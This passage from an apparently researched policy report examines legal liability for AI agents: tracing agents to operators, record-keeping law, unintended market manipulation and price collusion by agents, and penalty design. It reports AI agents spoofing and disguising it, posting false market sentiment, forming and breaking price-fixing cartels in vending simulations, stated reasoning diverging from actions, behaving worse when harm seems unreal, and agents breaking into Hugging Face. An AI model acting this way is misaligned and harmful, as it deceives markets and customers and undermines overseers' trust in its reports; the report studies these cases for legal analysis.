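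Thirty days is long enough for the search itself, because the unit knows to the minute when it sent its reply. The limit matters more for proving earlier harm. If the pensioner notices the payment on her bank statement after three weeks and the police take another three to act, the vendor may find the account but have already deleted its record of her bill. A filter could have flagged the bill at the time, which would have preserved the record, but a false bill may look too ordinary to flag. A rule requiring vendors to preserve an account's remaining records as soon as an investigator asks would help prove the harm to later victims.

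OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company does not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. The August announcement also previewed a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the text stays on the customer's own computers, or on OpenAI's but encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff would learn only the type of activity and how serious it was.

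From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offered them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they couldn't send confidential material to such a service. Anthropic relented in September, as Willing reports. It announced a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage, and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until the system was ready.

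This leaves the evidence needed for tracing with the operator instead of the vendor. The operator can still search its records when the police ask, but it can also delete them if it is dishonest. In principle, the new monitoring systems could scan passing text for an investigator's signal and report only that they had found it. But OpenAI designed its system to detect misuse, and a police signal is supposed to look like an ordinary message. Vendors would have to agree to add that function, and their most privacy-conscious customers would probably object. Petty fraudsters may not qualify for these agreements, although a thief with a bank's password could be covered by the bank's agreement.

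### Duties to keep records

The retention periods above are company policies, which vendors can change, as Anthropic did twice in three months. European Union law includes record-keeping duties, but they haven't taken effect yet.

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that their functioning can be traced, for instance to identify a dangerous malfunction. The Act calls organisations that use a system "deployers", which roughly means operators. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

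Both duties concern only high-risk systems, and as of December 2026 neither binds anyone yet. They were due to apply to the main group, which the Act lists by use, from 2 August 2026. According to Cooley, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force a week before that date. It moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety rules already cover. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems in the main group that are on the market before 2 December 2027 will fall under the requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

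An agent that sends bills or tries to win back customers would probably never count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cite an early estimate that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act. A duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot has applied since 2 August 2026. The pensioner would then know that a machine was writing to her, but not whose machine it was, and a fraudster would ignore the duty.

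Voluntary guidance goes further. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every action and handover between agents, with a lasting ID for each instance so that investigators can tell identical copies apart. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires this kind of logging of companies that adopt it. The 2026 guidance also suggests deciding in advance which party is responsible for what, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. This is good advice for companies that work together, but such an arrangement can't bind parties that haven't agreed to it.

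### Who may ask, and who gets read

A tool for unmasking fraudsters could also unmask a whistleblower or a company's critics. Chocron and colleagues therefore propose that vendors accept requests only from bodies they have registered in advance, such as a police force or an approved company. Victims would report to one of these bodies. The vendor would record each request and review it before naming anybody.

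When a loss is around $2,000, it is hard to find an organization willing to pursue it. The police may never open the pensioner's case, but her bank has more reason to because it sees many similar payments. Letting banks, online platforms and consumer agencies request traces would make tracing far more useful for diffuse harm, but also easier to abuse. A sensible compromise would set different rules for the two outcomes in the protocol's last step. A bank could ask the vendor to find and suspend the account, but only a court could order the vendor to reveal the account holder's name.

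Tracing an agent also puts innocent customers' privacy at risk, because the vendor searches the private conversations of everyone who was active at the time. An exact search for an invented reference number exposes almost nothing, because it returns only the session that contains the number. A search for semantic signals may lead staff to read dozens of unrelated customers' conversations. This risk is a reason to use lexical signals whenever the operator seems merely careless, and to repeat the exchange before anyone reads the conversations.

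The protocol also assumes that vendors are honest. Chocron and colleagues think the law and concern for their reputation will keep vendors from giving false answers or warning the operator. But if vendors had to pay for harm by their agents, a vendor that confirmed a match would give the victim evidence against itself. It could instead report that it had found nothing. Investigators could check for this by opening accounts under other names, running harmless agents on them, and asking the vendor to find signals the investigators had sent to those agents.

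### How much tracing each view needs

Relying on existing law alone requires very little tracing when a company acts openly, but a great deal when the operator hides. To convict a fraudster, prosecutors would have to link the act to a session, the session to an account, and the account to a person. A ranked list of candidates could justify further investigation, but it would be poor evidence in a criminal trial without payment records or the account's own logs. If hidden operators mostly use private models, relying on existing law alone would do little for their victims.

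Tracing is also an alternative to agent identifiers. With tracing, nobody has to register in advance and honest operators stay anonymous until someone complains, which avoids much of the damage to privacy. But each trace requires an investigation, and no shop will investigate a $6 reservation. Tracing therefore works better for catching a persistent fraudster than for dealing with a fault in a popular product.

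To make a vendor pay for a faulty agent, a victim may need to know only which vendor's product caused the harm, so a match that can't distinguish between two of that vendor's customers would be enough. If a vendor is liable for a customer's fraud only once it had reason to know of it, the harm has to be traced to the customer's account, because the vendor's reason to know would come from earlier complaints about that account. Market-share liability doesn't require tracing individual harms, but it is the least accurate way to divide damages.

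Holding agents themselves liable requires the most detailed tracing. A session may end within minutes, and one account may run hundreds of agents, so tracing a harm to a session or account would not show which lasting agent, with which assets, a court should penalise. The A-corp would solve this with signed credentials. For agents outside that system, tracing could find the human account holder, which brings the case back to human liability.

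### A field test

Nobody yet knows how often tracing would work on real complaints. Suppose 60 percent of harmful agents run on models from vendors that take part, the search finds the right account 90 percent of the time, and 70 percent of those accounts lead to the person responsible. Investigators would then find the person responsible in about 38 percent of cases. Only the 90 percent figure has any experimental support, and that comes from artificial conversations and practice websites, not a vendor's live traffic.

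In a useful trial, researchers would open several hundred accounts across the main vendors, some through resellers and some with no data retention, and run harmless agents on them amid normal traffic. An authorised body that didn't know which vendor hosted which agent would try to trace each one. It would also send vendors requests asking them to trace signals that nobody had placed, to see how often they named an innocent customer. The researchers would record how many accounts the vendors found, how long it took, and how many private conversations staff had to read.

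In the other part, investigators would take a random sample of perhaps 500 real complaints in which the suspected agent was still in contact with the victim, and try to trace each agent to its operator. If they found most of the operators, there would be little reason to make every honest operator register an agent. If they traced the planted agents easily but the real ones rarely, better searching would not help much, because the real operators would be using private models, stolen accounts or vendors outside the scheme. Identity checks at the banks and platforms those agents use would then be the better investment.

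## Does the law need an intention? Market manipulation and price fixing by agents

Even when investigators know whose agent caused a harm, they may still have to prove what its operator intended. Some harassment laws and most American laws on market manipulation require this proof. Researchers have tested the problem by giving trading and pricing programs no goal except to make money. Some of the programs have done things that would be illegal if a person did them on purpose.

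In a pump-and-dump, someone who owns a share spreads false or exaggerated good news about it, waits for others to push up the price, and sells. In spoofing, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, so that other people see demand or supply that isn't real. In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without agreeing to, because each has learned that undercutting the others costs more than it gains.

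### A trading program with a social media account

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, put a trading program into a simulated market that replayed real Nasdaq orders. About every thirty seconds, the program chose how many shares to buy or sell and a score for the mood of a social media post about the stock, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model then wrote the post to match the score. About once a minute, a second program read a sample of posts and traded on whether they sounded positive or negative.

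The trading program learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and its only reward was the change in its portfolio's value. Byrd stresses that it "did not know what its actions meant". In the comparison runs, the same two programs traded in the same market, but the trading program couldn't post.

Each set-up had 180 trials across nine stocks and funds. When the trading program could post, its average profit rose from about $533 to $803 a day, or 50 percent, and it gained on seven of the nine. The program that read the posts lost only about $3 more a day ($20 instead of $17), so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from the other orders in the market.

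The 50 percent is a rough figure, because results varied widely and each stock had only 20 trials. The market was also easy to manipulate, because the replayed traders couldn't react and the program that read the posts never learned to discount them. Some posts were plainly false, including one that accused other traders of a pump-and-dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened. The title of a conference paper that followed in November, Byrd's *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025), points to the difficulty for a court, which is that such manipulation may be unintended.

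Programs seem to discover spoofing just as easily. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) wrote a program that spoofed on purpose and trained software to recognise the pattern. He then replaced the spoofer with a program that only sought profit, and it found that spoofing was its best strategy. When he reduced its reward for anything the software recognised as spoofing, the program stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another experiment, in which a model learned to disguise its spoofing as the ordinary business of standing ready to buy and sell. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) explains that such programs pursue the objective they are given and don't distinguish useful profits from harmful ones.

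### How two sellers can keep a price high without talking

Two vending machines stand side by side, each run by a different agent. Each agent buys water for $1.50 a bottle. Every day 100 people each buy one bottle from the cheaper machine, or split evenly between the two if the prices are the same. For simplicity, the agents can charge only $2.50 or $2.10. The table shows each machine's daily profit.

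| | B charges $2.50 | B charges $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $2.50** | A $50, B $50 | A $0, B $60 |
| **A charges $2.10** | A $60, B $0 | A $30, B $30 |

1. On any single day, A does better with the low price. It earns $60 instead of $50 if B's price is high, and $30 instead of nothing if B's is low. The same goes for B, so if they competed for only one day, both would charge $2.10.
2. But they compete every day, and B's agent has a simple rule: charge whatever A charged yesterday.
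3. On Monday A cuts its price and earns $60, which is $10 more than usual.
4. On Tuesday B matches the cut. Both earn $30, so A is now $10 worse off than if it had done nothing, and it loses another $20 for each day the low price lasts. Going back to $2.50 on Tuesday would be worse still, since B would take every customer that day.
5. After a few such attempts, A's agent learns not to cut. If A also copies B's price, B has the same reason to leave its own price alone, and both stay at $2.50.

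Customers now pay 40 cents more for each bottle, or $40 a day in total. Nobody has lied to them, and the agents have not communicated with each other.

The same prices could also come about without any threat. Both agents might charge $2.50 because neither has ever tried a lower price, in which case a price cut would succeed. An outsider who saw only the prices couldn't tell the two cases apart.

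### Traders that learn to hold back

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that fairly simple programs could learn to price above the competitive level. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running score for each action it could take in each situation.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) looked for the same thing in a simulated stock market. If a share costs $9 and two traders know it is worth $10, both want to buy, but every order pushes the price closer to $10. They earn more in total if both buy modestly, although each is tempted to buy more. Their restraint is bad for everyone else because prices reflect less of what the informed traders know.

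Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, with two learning traders in the basic set-up. A session ended only when neither trader had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. The traders earned more than they would have by competing, "without agreement, communication, or intent", and they did so in two ways.

In markets with little random trading, a sharp price move was a sign to each program that the other had probably traded aggressively. Both then traded aggressively for a while, which lowered their profits. This works much like B matching A's price cut. Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial intelligence".

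In markets with a lot of random trading, a mechanism called "artificial stupidity" produced the same result. If a program placed a large order when random orders moved the price against it, it recorded a heavy loss. It then rarely tried a large order again, so it never learned that large orders were profitable on average. Good luck had no lasting effect, because the program kept repeating whatever had worked until its results averaged out. Both programs ended up trading cautiously, without either punishing the other.

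In the Bloomberg Law column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) asked how anyone could collude without an agreement, or do wrong without intent. His objection to the word is reasonable, since collusion usually means a secret deal. But other investors lose the same amount of money whether or not economists call the behavior collusion.

### Language models as sellers

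Q-learning traders needed between 20 million and about 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, which at one trade a second would take roughly eight months to 1,600 years. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models could collude without this long training. Agents built on GPT-4 set prices above the competitive level in a game of a few hundred rounds, although they had not been trained for the task or told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Soon afterwards, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reported that agents selling several products divided up the market between them.

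Later results depend heavily on the model and the set-up. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), identical agents that cared about future profits raised prices by 22 percent when they ran on DeepSeek-R1 and by 57 percent on a more recent closed model. Using models of different sizes didn't reliably help customers, because the smaller model sometimes followed the larger one's price.

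These experiments measured prices, which can't show whether anyone was enforcing them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement directly. They copied a running simulated market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. Some response is normal, because even a seller maximizing only today's profit will match about 30 to 45 percent of a rival's price cut.

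When one seller was forced to cut its price, Q-learning sellers responded by cutting theirs 1.3 times as much, so the first cut was unprofitable. These programs had learned to punish price cuts. When Tran and Yu repeated the trading experiment, the programs went 86 percent of the way from competition to a full cartel, but neither reacted when the other deviated. This result supports the "artificial stupidity" explanation.

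Untrained language models rarely punished rivals. Of the nine that Tran and Yu tested as sellers, only GPT-5.2 did. It fully matched a 10 percent price cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. GPT-5.5, which they tested as a trader, behaved much like an ordinary competitor.

Training could produce high prices with or without punishment for price cuts. Tran and Yu trained a very small model against a rival that copied its prices, and it learned to keep them high but never to punish a cut. When they trained the same model against a rival that often cheated by cutting its price, it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of either version earned about one and a half times the competitive profit when they met, but only copies of the second version could enforce the high prices, and only in four of nine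 training runs. Even those copies could not deter small cuts.

What the agents wrote did not reliably predict what they did. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate. Other models wrote about them in up to 16 percent of their responses but never followed through. A prosecutor who treated an agent's written reasoning as a confession could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

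### Price fixing by email

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, created *Vending-Bench 2*. Epoch AI describes it as a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, choosing stock, setting prices and haggling with suppliers. In the "Arena" version, several agents compete at the same location and can email one another, which allows them to make explicit deals.

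Price cartels have appeared there repeatedly. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had formed one that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Its successor, Opus 4.8, formed cartels less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in a separate set of business simulations, the next model, Fable 5, formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted them.

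Fable 5 wrote that price fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In the AISI study, Mythos 5 showed a similar mismatch between what it said and what it did.

In July, three newer models competed, each paying $1.50 per drink. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and after the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Moonshot's Kimi K3. Sol finished first with about $7,400, according to TechFeed. Customers lose little from a cartel that collapses this quickly, but the agents still made the kind of agreement that competition law forbids.

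### What American law requires

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers the traditional pump-and-dump. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must prove scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, so carelessness is not enough. Lower courts generally accept recklessness too, which means ignoring a danger so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it.

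The intent that commodities law requires depends on the offence. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, can punish reckless fraud, but to prove traditional price manipulation it must show that the trader specifically intended to create an artificial price. Congress defined spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", and under the CFTC's guidance recklessness is not enough.

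Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the spoofing ban, also used software. Prosecutors proved his intent partly through the programmer, who testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act like a decoy. In Byrd's experiment, nobody asked for a decoy, so prosecutors would have had no such testimony.

Suppose an investment firm connected a program like Byrd's to a real social media account, and its false posts cost 50,000 small investors $10 each. The firm could say it had only told the program to make money, but that defence is less convincing now that Byrd has published his results. A firm that now lets a profit-seeking program post about the shares it trades, without anyone checking the posts, comes close to recklessness. Under parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also act against carelessly misleading statements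 in the sale of securities, although investors generally can't sue under that section themselves. If the same program spoofed, the firm's recklessness would not be enough to breach the spoofing ban.

Ayres and Balkin would fill this gap by presuming that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Another solution already exists for licensed firms. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists rules from the SEC, the brokers' self-regulator FINRA and the EU that require limits on risk before each trade, a way to shut a program down, and monitoring for manipulative patterns. To enforce these duties, a regulator only has to show that the firm lacked the required controls, not what anybody intended. The duties work less well for an unlicensed person who trades cryptocurrency with an agent on a laptop.

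### The European test of effects

Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a person manipulates the market by placing an order or doing anything else that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about a financial instrument's supply, demand or price. Pushing the price to an abnormal or artificial level also counts. Neither test requires intent, and the article expressly mentions algorithmic trading.

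A spoofing program would therefore break the rule even if its operator had never heard of spoofing. The operator could avoid liability by showing that the orders had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Spreading false information, such as the posts about shares, breaks the rule only if the person who spread it knew or ought to have known that it was false. This test is close to negligence, and a firm that never checked its program's posts would find it hard to defend itself.

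Intent does matter for the harshest penalties. A separate directive requires EU countries to make serious market manipulation a crime when it is intentional. It seems right to reserve prison for people who meant to cheat, and to let regulators fine or stop a firm whose program, on its own, misled the market.

An effects test could catch honest traders. Market-making firms cancel most of their orders as prices move, and some of those orders may mislead somebody. The defence for legitimate reasons covers some of these cases, but to use it a firm has to explain its orders, which may be difficult when a learning program chose them. Firms would probably respond by using simpler programs or, as Byrd did, by adding penalties for suspicious patterns. Both would cost them some profit, which is acceptable if that profit came from misleading people.

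The traders in Dou and colleagues' experiments would be harder to catch even under this rule. They only bought less than they would have in a competitive market, and an order is hard to call misleading just because it is small.

### When machines agree, and when they don't

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts have long held that firms don't break it merely by watching each other and keeping prices high. Dou and colleagues point out that enforcement relies on finding explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, so it mostly doesn't cover collusion that programs learn by themselves. EU competition law also requires an agreement or some form of coordination between firms. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers financial markets, so it doesn't apply to consumer goods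 such as bottled water.

The Arena agents' conduct would be much easier to prosecute than that of the two silent machines. They proposed a minimum price in writing and accepted it. If human managers had sent those emails, prosecutors would have a straightforward case. A court would still have to treat the agents' agreement as their companies' agreement, but contract law already binds companies to deals that their software makes. An offer may be enough even if the rival refuses, because the FTC has treated invitations to fix prices as an unfair method of competition.

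When agents exchange no messages, a ban based on effects alone would go too far, because a shop that matches its neighbour's price cut is usually competing, and a high price may only reflect high costs. A narrower rule, suggested by Tran and Yu's method, would forbid sellers from using agents whose responses to a rival's price cut make the cut unprofitable. Regulators could test a company's agent by running it in a copy of its market and forcing a rival to cut its price. But the copy would have to be realistic, and the test would clear two agents that keep prices high through "artificial stupidity", although their customers pay just as much.

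California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff who alleges facts that make an agreement plausible does not have to rule out the possibility that the sellers acted independently.

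If one vendor rented the same pricing agent to both vending machines, and the agent used each machine's prices to set the other's, it would probably count as a common pricing algorithm under AB 325. That alone would not break the law. The buyers of water would still need to show an agreement or coercion, and the owners might not know they shared a vendor. If each owner had built its own agent, the new ban wouldn't apply. AB 325 makes it easier to sue over shared software but largely doesn't address tacit collusion between independent agents.

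Shared software is still a sensible target. In Tran and Yu's experiment, the model that learned to match a cheater's prices enforced a cartel when it was paired with a copy of itself. Competitors that rent agents from the same vendor could create that situation without meaning to. Dou and colleagues compare this arrangement to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier rather than directly.

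### From simulations to real markets

The simulations show that manipulation and collusion can arise without instructions, but not how often they would in practice. Real markets have more sellers, changing costs and customers who go elsewhere. An agent's rivals also change their software, so a strategy that took millions of rounds to learn may be out of date before it is useful. Language models don't need those millions of rounds, but the best test of them so far found little enforcement of collusive prices.

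The vending machine results have a different weakness. Fable 5 often justified its conduct by noting that the customers weren't real. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson worries that such a test may show only how a model behaves when it thinks nobody can get hurt (AI Engineer, 2026). In at least one version, the instructions also threatened to shut down the less profitable agents, according to the notes on Anthropic's testing in *Andon Labs*. Few shops would put that threat in a prompt, though many would ask for the highest possible profit.

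Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines, with total sales of just over $14,000. The machines all have the same owner, so they can't show whether competing sellers would collude, but a similar experiment with several owners would be cheap.

People use automated tools to manipulate real markets. Ding, Luo and Xu (2025) studied 6,000 "meme coins", cryptocurrencies that trade mostly on jokes and attention, and found that fake comments and sham trades attracted buyers and moved wealth between them. But the people who use those tools want to cheat. In Germany, the economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two petrol stations competed, margins rose only after both appeared to have adopted pricing software. This is the closest we have to real evidence of tacit collusion by algorithms, although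 the economists had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software. The software was also of an older kind, not agents built on language models.

No regulator or court appears to have documented a case of an AI agent manipulating a real market without anyone intending it. Such a case would be hard to distinguish from deliberate fraud.

Official warnings in 2026 have focused on larger events. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they might all make the same trades at once. Agents that sell together can do great damage without misleading anyone, so rules against manipulation would not help much.

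### Which view deals best with unintended manipulation?

Existing law works better here than its intent requirements suggest, at least for licensed trading firms, because they already have to supervise their programs and their regulators can inspect the records. American law mainly lacks an effects test like the European one for spoofing and misleading trades. Congress could add one for civil penalties and leave the criminal offences as they are.

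Identifying agents helps less here than with false bills or threats, because stock exchanges and brokers already know whose account placed each order. EU rules also require trading firms to record which algorithm made a decision. But an exchange can't see when a social media account praising a share belongs to the program selling it. Linking agents' trading and social media accounts would expose this quickly.

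Giving agents their own liability, as *How to Count AIs* proposes, looks unnecessary for this problem. Byrd penalized spoofing by changing a program's reward, and an operator can do the same without giving the program property or a legal identity. Operators would have a good reason to do so if they had to pay for misleading trades regardless of intent.

Developers and vendors matter most in pricing cases, because overcharged customers see nothing to report. Before renting agents to both vending machines, a vendor could test whether they punish price cuts, and it could change every copy if they do. It would be reasonable to make the vendor pay if it skipped that test. When each owner has built its own agent, no vendor sees both sides, and neither this rule nor any existing one would get the customers their 40 cents back.

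## Do penalties work when each loss is small?

Even a rule that requires no proof of intent will not deter people if breaking it is profitable. That depends on how often the authorities catch violators and how much those violators have to pay. When each loss is small, violators tend to be caught rarely and to pay little.

### The right fine for an act that usually goes unpunished

The economist Gary Becker put this problem into mathematical form in 1968, reviving an idea of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in an economics dictionary, give the basic argument:

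1. A person can gain *g* from an act that harms others by *h*.
2. The authorities catch the person with probability *p* and impose a fine *f*. On average, the act therefore costs the person *p* × *f*.
3. Someone who goes by the average will act whenever *g* is more than *p* × *f*.
4. Society would want the act only when *g* is more than *h*. The two conditions match if *p* × *f* = *h*, so the fine should be *h*/*p*.

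If an agent's false bill does $200 of harm and the authorities catch one sender in a hundred, the fine has to be $200 ÷ 0.01, or $20,000 per bill, for the average penalty to match the harm. If a court only made the sender repay the $200, each false bill would cost the sender $2 on average, and sending them would be very profitable.

For fraud, $20,000 is a minimum. The fraudster gains what the victim loses, so at that level he just breaks even. The formula also counts his gain as a benefit to society, which few people would accept. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, note that if such gains don't count, society would want more deterrence, possibly enough to stop the act completely. (Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply the same reasoning to punitive damages.)

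An operator who sends many bills may be easier to deter than the formula implies. Suppose each bill has its own 1 percent chance of exposing the operator, and the operator's records then reveal all the other bills.

| Bills sent | Chance of exposure | Fine needed per bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $20,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | about $2,090 |
| 100 | 63% | about $315 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | about $200 |

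This is a good reason to make vendors preserve an account's records. But preserving them doesn't help against a thousand operators who send one bill each, or against an operator who runs a private model and hides well. If investigators can't trace him from the first bill, they probably can't trace him from later ones either.

Very high fines are also dangerous when investigators make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell point out that fining innocent people weakens deterrence, because it narrows the gap between what lawbreakers and law-abiding people can expect to pay. If an agent ran on a company's stolen credentials, the company could be fined $20,000 for every $200 bill the agent sent.

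### Operators with nothing to take

An offender can't pay a fine larger than what he owns. For example, an operator who sends fraudulent $200 bills might own $5,000 and have already spent the money from his frauds. If the authorities catch one sender in a hundred, the largest fine he can pay costs him $50 on average, so each bill is still worth sending. To deter him with fines alone, they would have to catch at least four in a hundred.

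Large fines can make enforcement look stronger than it is. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had ordered robocallers to pay $208.4 million since 2015, but the government had collected $6,790.

Prison is the usual answer to offenders who can't pay fines. Because it costs society far more than a fine, Polinsky and Shavell would use it only once fines have exhausted the offender's wealth, and only if the extra deterrence prevents enough harm to justify that cost. Someone who sends ten false bills has much less reason to fear prison than Michael Smith, whose streaming fraud made millions.

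For careless operators, the law could punish the risky act instead of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell's example is storing chemicals in a substandard tank, which an inspector can penalise before the tank leaks. Suppose that running a billing agent without any checks has a 5 percent chance of doing $40,000 of harm. If enforcement were certain, a $2,000 fine for running the agent would deter as well as a $40,000 fine for the harm, and the operator with $5,000 could pay it. But somebody has to inspect the agents, which is feasible when firms rent them from a vendor and nearly impossible when they run on private laptops.

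### 100,000 victims and no lawsuits

Polinsky and Shavell explain that societies can leave enforcement to private lawsuits when victims know who harmed them, as they usually do after a broken contract or a car accident. But when losses are small, private lawsuits aren't enough, even if victims know who harmed them.

Suppose a company's AI agent charges 100,000 customers a false cancellation fee of $150. Suing would cost each customer $400, which she couldn't recover. Even a customer certain to win would end up $250 worse off by suing, so nobody sues and the company keeps $15 million. If all the customers sued separately, they would together spend $40 million to recover $15 million.

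In a class action, one customer sues on behalf of all 100,000, so if the case costs $4 million, that comes to $40 each. In American federal courts, however, the claims must share common questions of law or fact. In most class actions for damages, those questions must also outweigh the ones that affect only individual customers.

If every customer paid a false fee after reading the same letter, their claims would probably meet this test. But an agent can write 100,000 different messages. The company could then argue that a court must hear each claim separately, because some customers had agreed to the fee, some were never misled and others owed the money. The customers would do better to sue over something that affected them all, such as the company's decision to let its agent add charges without review.

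They may also have signed away their right to a class action. *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) began as a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce contracts that made customers bring such disputes individually, before a private arbitrator. The meal-box company could put such a clause in its terms. The clause wouldn't bind the pensioner, who never agreed to the terms, but she would still have trouble finding someone to sue.

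### A fixed sum for each violation

A legislature can also set damages in advance, regardless of how much the victim lost. American robocall law, for example, gives people $500 for each illegal call, and up to three times as much if the caller knowingly broke the law.

If the false cancellation fee carried damages of $500, a customer who sued alone would gain $100, which is probably too little to be worth the trouble. A class action would be worth $50 million, over three times the harm. By Becker's reasoning, $500 is the right penalty for a $150 loss if three violations in ten lead to payment. If every violation does, the penalty is too high, and one honest mistake in an agent's instructions could bankrupt a small firm.

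Per-violation penalties add up quickly when many people are affected. The Deep Dive's *Class Action Accuses OpenAI of Routing ChatGPT Queries to Meta and Google* describes a privacy lawsuit that seeks $5,000 per violation under California law. If 100,000 people each had one violation, the total would be $500 million.

Federal courts also require each person who claims damages to have suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them sue over the marking, because the agency had not sent the others' reports to other businesses. People who paid a false fee would meet this requirement, but people who ignored a false bill might not.

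A fixed penalty works best against a known company that has money. It doesn't identify a hidden operator, though a large enough penalty might persuade lawyers to pay for the search.

### Regulators and attorneys general

The FTC and the state attorneys general can sue without organising the victims into a class, but the FTC's power to obtain money is limited. It can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but generally only from companies that broke a specific rule or an earlier order, or that knew the FTC had already found the practice unlawful. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the agency's quickest route to refunds for victims. A company whose agent invents a new kind of deception may therefore face little more than an order to stop at first.

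State penalties can be more useful. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A $10,000 penalty would be enough for the $150 fee if the state punished at least 1.5 percent of violations. For the $200 bill, which authorities punish only 1 percent of the time, the formula requires $20,000.

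Attorneys general can't pursue everything, and their recent actions against OpenAI have concerned dramatic events. Fortune (2026) reports that the Florida complaint alleges ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). These cases show that states can act within weeks when a well-known company fails conspicuously, but they are poor evidence that anyone would investigate a false $150 fee from a little-known company.

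### The banks behind the spam

When wrongdoers are hidden or penniless, the law can instead place a duty on a company they can't do without. Researchers can find out whether such a company exists, as they once did for email spam.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the email to the sale. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and picked out the sites that sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Then they placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money. The 76 orders for which they received payment details went through 13 banks. When they weighted the results by the amount of spam, three banks handled over 95 percent of the trade.

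Spammers could replace almost everything else cheaply. Web addresses cost less than $1 each in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10, but a new account for taking card payments required days or weeks of checks. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many sellers had changed banks by then, but only one of the banks was new.

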